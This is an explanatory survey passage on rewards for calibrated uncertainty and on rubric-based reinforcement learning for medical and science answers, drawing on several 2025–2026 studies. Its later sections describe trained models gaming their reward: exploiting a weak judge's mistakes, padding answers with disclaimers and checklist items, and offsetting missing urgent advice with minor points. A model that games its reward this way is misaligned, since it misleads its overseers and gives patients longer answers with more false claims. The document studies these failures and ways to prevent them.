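If models hedged mainly when they were wrong, readers could use the hedges as warnings, and a penalty would remove useful information. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested this in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) with five open-weight models and 142 factual questions. Each model answered two versions of every question, one complete and one with a key detail missing, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?"

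Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The difference is real, but hedges were too rare to be much use, since 75.3% of wrong answers had none. About 44% of all attempted answers were wrong, so a reader could learn very little from the absence of a hedge. Sadi and colleagues summarize the signal with AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer is worded more cautiously than a right one, counting ties as half. It was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance level.

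The models also rarely signaled that they were guessing. When the key detail was missing, they asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they answered, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. Only 5.7% of the answers stated which person or thing the model had assumed, or noted that information was missing. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to the full questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

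Some of this weakness may come from the setup. The models were told to answer concisely, which could discourage hedging, and the coders grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. The study also examined finished models, so it doesn't show whether factuality training made their hedges better or worse.

Well-placed hedges help people reject wrong statements. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the statements they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. When hedges were instead based on the model's own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on actual errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the correct statements that the model had wrongly flagged fell from 87% to 49%. Neither of these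 last two changes was statistically significant, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a misplaced hedge does harm even when nothing in the sentence is false.

### Rewarding calibrated uncertainty

Penalizing hedges in general would discourage the useful ones too. The alternative is to reward calibration, which means that claims stated with 70% confidence turn out to be right about 70% of the time. One way is to ask for a number and score it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the claim is right, 0 if it is wrong). If a claim's true probability is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected penalty is

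$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. For a claim that is 90% likely, stating 90% costs 0.09 on average and stating 50% costs 0.25. For a claim that is only 50% likely, stating 50% costs 0.25 and stating 90% costs 0.41. Evasion and bluffing both lose to honesty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds this score to an ordinary reward for correct answers and proves that the combined reward favors predictions that are both accurate and calibrated.

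Long answers need a confidence for each claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, found that a single reward for accuracy and calibration taught the model to state high confidence in every claim, because that was the easiest way to raise the reward as accuracy improved. They therefore trained the two separately. The model first learns to list its claims with a confidence for each. It then learns from pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidences. The preferred answer in each pair has higher confidence in the correct claims and lower confidence in the false ones.

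Reinforcement learning rewards factuality only after that. Each correct claim earns 0.4 and each incorrect one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth including if it is more than 60% likely to be right. This update excludes the confidence statements to protect what the model has already learned. If the claims are irrelevant or too vague to verify, the whole answer gets −1. The model therefore can't use vague wording to avoid penalties, and has to make definite claims and express any doubt in the confidence number.

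On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% for the starting model to 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for the three-term reward in Chen and colleagues' *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. On LongFact, it rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, compared with 79.4% for the three-term reward. Most of the gain on biographies came in the calibration stage, even though the paired answers in that stage made the same claims. Liu and Wang also report that, on a test with reference lists, the model covered about as many of the expected facts as before.

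Calibration improved less consistently. On LongFact, the AUROC for telling correct claims from incorrect ones by their stated confidence rose from 0.591 to 0.669 after training. On biographies, the trained model produced a larger share of correct claims, but the AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676 and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.124 to 0.189.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful answers. A model that is right half the time and attaches "50%" to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help anyone pick out the errors. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) reward text that enables a reader to give calibrated answers to related questions, so hedging increases the reward only if it improves the reader's predictions. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained this way was significantly better calibrated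 than models tuned for factuality, with comparable accuracy.

Telling a model to hedge is much less effective. In one test in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), such an instruction slightly increased the calibration error of a small Mistral model, from 0.239 to 0.251. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separate confidence from wording. They train the model to give each sentence a score that matches how consistently the model repeats that content across several attempts, and a second model then turns the scores into suitable phrases. The hedges are honest rather than evasive because they reflect the model's own uncertainty, but a model that consistently repeats a mistake will still sound sure of it.

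## Medical and science checklists that reward inclusion

Penalizing false claims encourages silence, filler and vagueness. Rewards based on rubrics, the weighted checklists written for single prompts, tend to have the opposite bias, because a response loses points for omitting a listed item but often loses none for adding something false or irrelevant.

In May 2026, a team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, published a test of what such rewards do to medical and scientific answers. After training, the answers covered more of the checklist, but they were also longer and contained more false claims. Three leading models compared the medical answers from before and after training. They usually chose the new answers as better when they were given the checklist, but the old ones when they weren't.

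### The checklists and the judges

The checklists came from a collection covering about 110,000 questions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, had several AI models write criteria for each question and merged the results. They then added harder criteria, based on whatever made the best sample answers exceptional. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria on average. (This Li is not the lead author of the Baidu study of fact checklists.) The reward is an additive score, expressed as a share of the available points:

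$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 3 points and misses one worth 2 earns 0.8.

The Scale AI team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. It did four training runs, using medical and science prompts, each with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results. On medical answers from the starting model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria and the weak judge on 82.9%. On science answers, the figures were 92.1% and 75.8%.

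### When the judge misapplies the checklist

Some of the reward was undeserved. Among the criteria that the training judge newly credited as training went on, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% for medical answers under the weak judge. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The weak judge made a few recurring mistakes. It gave full credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, such as making a recommendation without the required reason. It treated implied content as if the answer had stated it. It also accepted text on the right topic in place of the specific claim the criterion required. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited these mistakes to a similar degree, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

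*MetaRubric* (2026) tested the same weak judge more directly. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, deleting everything needed to meet the criterion and leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying such weaknesses. Researchers plant biases in the judge and observe whether training exploits them.

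Judge error wasted part of the Scale AI training, but the medical model trained with the weak judge still finished better than it started. By the panel's strict count, it earned 0.25 of the available points at the start, about 0.38 midway and 0.36 at the end. The team also tested on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. There, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. A developer who saw only these numbers would conclude that a better judge had solved the problem.

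### When the judge is right and the checklist is incomplete

The team then used 500 prompts to compare the starting model with the final model from the strong judge's medical run. The same three panel models made the comparison twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. Since the judges were the same, the reversal must come from what they were asked to assess.

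In the second comparison, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. They saw every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The team repeated the comparison with HealthBench questions, which the model had not trained on.

| Quality | Medical prompts, before → after | Change | HealthBench, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
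| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | +1.07 | 4.60 → 5.44 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | −0.85 | 4.78 → 4.36 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | −1.10 | 5.82 → 5.56 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | −2.91 | 5.42 → 4.04 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | −0.15 | 5.11 → 5.14 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | −1.02 | 4.64 → 4.41 | −0.24 |

The errors shifted in the opposite direction from those under the factuality rewards. Omissions, which the rubric penalizes, became rarer, while falsehood, irrelevance and padding increased. On the medical prompts, each of the three judges rated the trained model higher for completeness and lower for factual correctness, relevance and conciseness.

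A stronger training judge reduced the decline in overall quality but did not eliminate it. Switching from the weak judge to the strong one cut the decline from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the science run with the strong judge, where the decline was smallest, the trained model won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

The judges' instructions probably exaggerate the preference for the old answers. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which is close to how the trained and untrained models' answers differ. Conciseness and relevance, two of the five qualities they assessed, also count against long answers. The judges had no checklist for the particular question, but their general one tended to favour brevity. Simply asking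 them to choose the better answer would have been a fairer test.

The effect appears smaller on HealthBench. Among the 718 pairs where both comparisons had a majority winner, judges without the rubric preferred the starting model in 57%, and judges with it preferred the trained model in 68%. The team links the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges giving rubric-free ratings didn't see them, so the smaller drop in those ratings must come from the questions.

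### What the checklists pay for

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) starts its explanation from how the criteria are worded, and distinguishes two kinds. Presence-based criteria test whether an answer contains something, such as a fact, a recommendation or a disclaimer, while absence-based criteria test whether it avoids something, such as errors or invented details. "Correctly states that X" is presence-based because it requires one particular fact.

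A model classified the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical prompts as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, while the remaining 1.2% was unclassified. The table gives the share of points earned in each category before and after training with the strong judge.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
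|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Respect for a limit or prohibition | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest increases came in disclaimers and topic mentions, which a model can supply without knowing much medicine. But the rise in completeness was partly real. Specific statements account for nearly half of the total gain because they are weighted heavily, and they include useful facts, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy.

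Checklists favor inclusion because experts or models can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can't list every way in which an answer might mislead, wander or overstate its case. Li and colleagues also had a practical reason for leaving out criteria with negative weights. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 63.2 on HealthBench with those criteria and 66.2 without them, a difference they attribute to judges' poor accuracy on such criteria. (Some of the remaining criteria still reward an absence, such as not inventing eligibility rules.) However, 76.1% of the weight on HealthBench is presence-based, so the higher score doesn't show that the answers were better without the penalties.

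The reward only weakly deters errors. With about 26 criteria per prompt, an average criterion is worth 3.9% of the reward, while all the criteria that require an answer to be free of errors are together worth 3.6% on average. If the model adds a sentence with a 20% chance of meeting another criterion and a 20% chance of being false, the expected gain is 0.2 × 3.9, or 0.78 points out of 100. The expected loss is at most 0.2 × 3.6, or 0.72 points, even if the judge notices every error. If the answer already contains an error, the loss is zero, because the whole answer passes or fails the criterion. The starting model earned only about a third of the points for correctness, so in many cases it had few of those points left to lose.

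*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes this diagnosis and blames additive scoring rather than the medical criteria themselves.

### More claims and more false claims

During training with the strong judge, the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The team also had a model extract and check the claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight stages of training. Both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect claims rose.

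The team compared answers to the same prompt at different stages to see what accompanied the increase. Pooling all the prompts would have been misleading because hard questions tend to produce both low rubric scores and many errors. For a given prompt, the score on presence-based criteria correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20). The score on absence-based criteria had almost no correlation with length or the number of claims.

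The correlation between presence-based scores and the *share* of claims that were incorrect was −0.01. Higher-scoring answers therefore had more errors mainly because they made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable. The judges' ratings for factual correctness are also based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer of the same accuracy gets a lower rating. That number matters to a patient who might act on any one of the claims, although a typical sentence may be about as reliable as before.

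The team accepts that these correlations don't establish a cause, since any two things that rise steadily during training will correlate. To test the explanation, the team proposes changing the weights, adding targeted penalties or updating the criteria during training. It also trained only one model per setting, so the results may partly reflect chance differences between runs. Medical and science experts graded sample criteria, and their verdicts matched the panel's reasonably well, but no person made the rubric-free comparison.

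### Errors that the checklist cannot catch

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one link in this explanation without training a model. They took medical answers written by OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric and judge. The inserted errors covered 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of their verdicts they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

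On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, comparing the rubric scores of an original answer and a version containing an error most often produced a tie. On HealthBench, the original won a majority of comparisons for only three of the 13 error types, and its overall win rate was 59.9%, counting ties as half a win. A rate of 50% would mean that the rubric scores didn't distinguish the two versions. Clinicians strongly agreed that dosage errors are dangerous, but these were among the errors the rubrics caught least often.

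Presence-based criteria can catch errors in facts that the rubric's writer thought to list. In a separate test with the method behind RubricHub, 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts. When Farrow and colleagues removed those criteria, the rate at which a correct answer beat a false one that was hard to detect, again counting ties as half, fell from 79.2% to 66.2%. Such criteria are much less useful against errors in the extra material that the reward encourages.

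Naming the error types in the rubric raised detection to 90.6% for invented evidence and 61.8% for wrong treatments. But someone has to anticipate each type of error, and the judge also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Checking claims against search results doesn't require predicting the errors. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, this check flagged about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody verified whether those flags were false alarms or real errors by o3, so it is unclear how useful the method would be as a training penalty.

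### Rubrics that did not lengthen answers

Rubric training doesn't always produce longer answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model's answers to health questions averaged 683 tokens before training. They fell to 425 tokens with human-written rubrics as the reward and to 364 with the paper's own reusable criteria. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics with the same Qwen model that Scale AI trained, and adjusting the scores for length did not change the ranking of its methods. The starting length, the balance of criteria and the training method probably all affect answer length. Short answers can still exploit a rubric in other ways, as *Health-SCORE* notes.

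HealthBench scores can mislead when answers differ in length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose answers to the benchmark's hard questions average about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol. The model's raw score was higher than those of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5. After a length adjustment that deducts about 7.8 points per 1,000 characters, it scored 25.25, behind GPT-5.6-sol at 41.21 and Claude Opus 5 at 31.97. The size of the deduction is a matter of judgment, because some answers need to be long.

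### Detecting an incomplete checklist

Stronger judges using the same rubric can reveal that the training judge is faulty. Evaluators can check whether the rubric itself is incomplete by comparing responses without it. Scale AI's version of this comparison also includes ratings for separate qualities, which can help evaluators decide what to add to the rubric.

The team also proposes a signal that requires no outside judge. At each stage, the model writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the checklist. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In the weak judge's medical run, it was smallest at step 250, the same step at which the panel's rubric score peaked. The gap is a useful guide to when to stop training with a poor judge, but it only measures how well the model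 has learned the checklist, so it can't reveal that the checklist is incomplete.

### Adding a penalty for false claims

The Chinese company Baichuan had the same problem with its medical models and tried to correct it by changing the reward. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that the company's previous model had learned from rubrics to write at length, use defensive templates and invent details. Once the model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain the remaining points, and it was more likely to get those details wrong.

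For the new model, Baichuan extracted the claims in each answer, checked them against medical sources and subtracted a penalty for the share that the sources refuted or left uncertain. The penalty is close to zero while the rubric score is below 0.75 and reaches full strength above 0.95. The company made it gradual because a fixed penalty had cut false claims but sharply reduced the HealthBench score. With the gradual penalty, refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% of the total and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1.

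This is stronger evidence than Scale AI's correlations, because Baichuan changed the reward and false claims fell. In a separate run without the penalty, the rate of false claims rose during training to about 8%, so rubric rewards can make individual claims less reliable as well as more numerous. Under the gradual penalty, an answer that covers little of the rubric loses almost no reward for false claims. True filler can also dilute the penalty, which depends on the share of claims that are false. Baichuan merges repeated claims and gives less weight to those that match the answer's sentences poorly, but neither step would catch a filler claim that is new and plainly worded.

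## Minor points that offset a serious error

Under additive scoring, an answer can miss the most important criterion on a rubric and make up the lost points by meeting several minor ones. This is known as compensation. In one version of the reward in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an essential criterion has a weight of 1 and an optional one has a weight of 0.3, so meeting four optional criteria earns more than meeting one essential criterion.

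*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) argues that compensation is the main reason rubric training damages medical answers. In its clearest example, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two physician-written criteria apply. The answer should recommend care with suitable urgency, without alarming the parent or burying the advice in text. It should also ask for the details that determine whether this is an emergency, or give advice for each likely situation. A model trained with additive scoring wrote about 1,800 words and failed both criteria, while one trained with the paper's own scoring method wrote half as much and met both.

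### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, the collection the Scale AI team used, and tested it on HealthBench. They measured coverage with HealthBench's full rubrics and appropriateness with a smaller set of physician-written criteria on matters such as emergency referrals, missing context and uncertainty. They did not use either set in training.

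Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700. These results are averages over three training runs. In an 8-billion-parameter version, appropriateness fell even further, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it every 50 steps, about 60% of the fall in appropriateness had happened by step 50 of 300.

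These scores came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose verdicts match physicians' nearly as well as physicians' verdicts match each other's (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge, though. It was only 8 points with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge, and 19 points with GPT-5.6-luna, which gave a much lower starting score. In comparisons of medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the starting model in 66% of the pairs where its choice was consistent, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

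### Testing a reward with edited answers

Before training a model, a developer can check whether minor points offset a serious error. The researchers took the starting model's answers to 300 training prompts, made one kind of edit at a time, and rescored the answers. The table shows the average change in reward, multiplied by 100, under additive scoring and two alternatives explained in the next part of this section.

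| Edit | Additive | Same criteria, grouped | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under additive scoring, naming one item raised the reward about eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowered it. The needless test didn't lower the reward at all. Paraphrasing, which shouldn't affect the reward, raised it by about a point, so it is fairer to measure the other edits against the paraphrase. By that measure, naming an item gains 6.2 points and deleting the key advice loses 2.0, which still leaves a large incentive to add items and little reason to protect important advice.

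The alternatives to additive scoring mostly remove the incentive to add minor points. They do much less to protect the key advice, since deleting it lowers the score no more under verbatim grouping than under additive scoring, and only slightly more under the full method. This is probably because many groups had already failed before the edit, so the deletion could not lower their scores further.

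### Criteria that stand or fall together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, keeps what the rubric asks for but changes how the points add up. Before training, a model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five groups. For each group it writes a short description of what a good answer achieves, with a failure clause stating what would make the answer fail. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k\, h_k\,(1-f_k)}{\sum_k W_k}$$

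where $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, $h_k$ is 1 if they all hold, and $f_k$ is 1 if the failure clause applies. In practice, the judge reads the description and gives each group a single yes or no.

Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has one group of two criteria. Saying when to seek urgent care is worth 6 points, and mentioning fluids is worth 4. The failure clause applies if the answer dismisses the fever as harmless.

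| Answer | Additive | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids only | 4 | 0 |
| Urgent care only | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Both, but calls the fever harmless | 10 | 0 |

Let $a$ be the chance that the answer covers urgent care and $b$ the chance that it covers fluids. If the two are independent and the failure clause doesn't apply, the expected reward is $6a + 4b$ under additive scoring and $10ab$ under grouping. Raising $b$ by ten percentage points always adds 0.4 to the additive reward. Under grouping, it adds 0.9 when $a$ is 90% but only 0.1 when $a$ is 10%, so covering fluids adds little unless the answer is also likely to cover urgent care.

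The second row shows a drawback of grouping. An answer that gives only the urgent advice gets no points, the same as an answer that gives no advice. The weights inside a group also stop mattering, because missing the 4-point criterion voids the group just as missing the 6-point one does. A badly chosen group could therefore encourage padding by making every minor item compulsory.

Points from some groups of criteria can also still make up for failing another group. In one of the paper's examples, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original 32 criteria include 8 points for stating that the pain followed an accident, which the user has just said, and 10 for listing urgent warning signs. ProRubric sorts the criteria into emergency recognition (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails emergency recognition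 but passes the rest still earns 174 of the 233 points, or about 75%.

### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with other versions of the reward. The scores below, judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are again averages over three runs, except for the starting model's.

| Reward or control | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
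| Starting model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, scored as a whole | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Additive, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, reweighted criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

The grouped version is the cleanest test of the scoring arithmetic, because it leaves every criterion's wording unchanged and only adds an instruction that all the criteria in a group must hold. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under additive scoring. The full method recovered 10.8, but it changes more than the arithmetic, because its failure clauses add new ways to fail an answer. Removing the sentences that stated those clauses lowered the result by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

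Length alone doesn't explain the damage. Halving the maximum answer length cut the average answer by 42% but raised appropriateness by only about a point. These answers were shorter than the full method's and scored almost 10 points lower. They were still more than twice as long as the starting model's, so the test doesn't show how a very short limit would have worked.

Reweighting didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical (13.5% of the total). They set the weights of formatting criteria (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%) to zero, and gave a weight of −1 to criteria that asked for needless tests (2.6%). They didn't change the wording or number of criteria, and each criterion still counted separately.

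This correction is sensible and its failure matters, but it is only one of many possible reweightings. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have risen from 13.5% of the positive weight to about 38%, so ordinary points would still have supplied most of the reward. Reweighting also can't penalize an error that no criterion mentions. Wu and colleagues could adjust a weight to change the amount of background in their answers because irrelevance was already on their list.

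Nominal weights can also mislead when judges give graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a judge's scores for meeting and missing a criterion may be wide for one criterion and narrow for another, so that equal weights produce unequal gains in reward. The judge in the reweighting experiment gave yes-or-no verdicts, so this doesn't explain the failure there.

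### One score for the whole checklist

Scoring the checklist as a whole worked as well as the full method and needs no groups. The judge reads all the criteria and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this approach scored 47.6 for appropriateness, against 45.8 for the full method. *Rubrics as Rewards* had already compared single scores of this kind with adding up separate verdicts.

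*KMed-31B Technical Report*, from the South Korean company NAVER, describes a similar comparison on a much larger model. After 200 training steps, additive scoring produced the higher raw result on HealthBench Hard, the benchmark's difficult questions, at 56.2 against 50.5 for whole-checklist scoring. After adjustment for length, additive scoring fell to 3.8 and whole-checklist scoring to 31.9. The additive model's answers were about twice as long and met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% for the other model. NAVER suggests that a single score for the whole checklist stops rising once another item no longer changes the judge's overall impression, whereas a sum keeps rising until the list runs out. It chose whole-checklist scoring for its final training.

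This supports changing the scoring, but it doesn't isolate the effect of minor points offsetting a serious error. A judge who gives one overall score can mark an answer down for being repetitive or unfocused even if no criterion mentions either fault. Overall scoring may therefore work partly because it catches faults the rubric omits.

### Compensation or an incomplete rubric?

The Scale AI study discussed in the previous section, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), blamed a similar reversal on faults missing from the rubrics, but had only correlations as evidence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried reweighting, one of the tests that study proposed. It rejected the earlier explanation and argued that only changing how criteria combine prevents the damage.

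Another of the paper's experiments suggests the opposite. The researchers kept additive scoring but added one general criterion to every rubric, requiring an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, depending on the question. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it had from grouping the original criteria, and coverage also rose slightly.

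The paper doesn't count this as part of its method because the new criterion largely overlaps with the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason not to advertise the score, but the result is still relevant to the cause because it shows that adding a missing fault to the rubric can repair some of the damage without changing how points are added up. The criterion seems to have acted mainly as a penalty for padding. Before training, the judge failed 54% of the starting model's answers on this criterion. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the failure rate to 82%, while deleting their key sentence raised it only to 57%.

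The full method alone recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points of appropriateness, and the extra criterion alone recovered 8.2. Together they recovered 17.1, raising appropriateness to 43.1. If compensation were the whole problem, the extra criterion should have added little once grouping had dealt with it. The evidence better fits two partly separate causes, since grouping the unchanged criteria supports the argument about scoring and adding a criterion supports the argument about missing content.

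Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, tried hierarchical scoring and different weightings, and checked how often each rubric picked the better of two existing answers. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every case. This suggests that the scoring rule matters little for ranking existing answers, but it doesn't settle what happens when the score becomes a reward. Training searches for answers that earn a high reward, including kinds that are rare or absent in a test set, so a scoring rule can rank ordinary answers well and still be easy to exploit.

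### How much the remedy repairs

With the full method, the model still scored 36.8, far below its starting score of 54.1. Part of the starting model's advantage probably comes from short, cautious answers, which are less likely to bury an urgent recommendation but also cover little of the rubric. Such answers would have an advantage if only appropriateness were scored, so the paper also reports coverage. Judges without a rubric disagreed about the overall result for medical questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the full method's answers in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model's in 80%.

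A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model kept appropriateness at 49.3 even under additive scoring, but the model changed little and coverage reached only 28.4.

The researchers also trained the same starting model to imitate RubricHub's sample answers, each the highest-scoring of six by rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the model scored about the same as the full method on the standard HealthBench test. Using a rubric to choose examples therefore did not cause the damage that optimizing the rubric score did. Imitation made the model worse on other measures, including a 5.7-point drop on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions. It also requires good answers to copy.

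### Other subjects give a mixed picture

The researchers repeated the training in science, dialogue and writing. To compare subjects, they scored 200 answers in each on four general criteria: addressing the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns of the table come from the test with edited answers under additive scoring.

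| Subject | Change after additive training | Change after full method | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In science, just naming an item earned no credit, because the criteria often require a derivation or a specific result. The model could still raise its reward by adding correct but unrequested material. Grouping the original criteria, scoring them as a whole, or rewriting them one by one recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the full method. The remedy in science therefore required both rewriting and grouping the criteria, which weakens the claim that arithmetic alone causes the problem.

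Two judges also disagreed about whether the science answers became worse overall. In rubric-free comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the additive model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, even though it had marked them down for redundancy. GPT-5.6-luna chose the starting model's answers in about 90% of decided pairs. The additive model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges seem to weight those qualities differently.

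Writing is the strongest counterexample to a general rule against additive scoring. Unrequested material raised the reward about as much as it did in dialogue, yet the answers improved. The researchers suggest that a writing model may work the extra material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. Users may also want breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests surveys of scientific literature, additive training scored 62.9 and the full method scored 61.1, because the full method sometimes left out niche cases.

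### Credit that depends on another criterion

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group as equally necessary. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is more selective. It points out that some criteria make sense only if another one holds, which additive scoring does not account for. For example, credit for using evidence well should depend on stating the evidence correctly, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

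Their method, GEAR, has a model draw a graph for each rubric, with arrows from the criteria that must hold to those that depend on them. When a required criterion fails, the dependent one keeps 60% of its credit if the link is weak and 20% if it is strong. It keeps nothing if the required criterion determines whether the dependent one applies at all. The judge gives probabilities rather than firm verdicts, so the reduction is gradual. For a criterion with a single requirement, the adjusted probability is

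$$\hat q = p\,\bigl(r + (1-r)\lambda\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the judge's probability that the criterion holds, $r$ is the probability that its requirement holds, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit it keeps when the requirement fails. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that an answer uses its evidence well but only 10% sure that the evidence is correct. With a strong link, the adjusted probability is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. Additive scoring would count the full 0.9.

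Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each scoring rule. On 500 held-out HealthBench questions, the average score was 56.7 with additive scoring and 62.9 with GEAR. A graph with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8, so the benefit depends on having the right links. Writing the conditions into the criteria and adding up the verdicts recovered roughly half of GEAR's gain across three benchmarks, so some of the problem lay in the wording, as in the science experiments.

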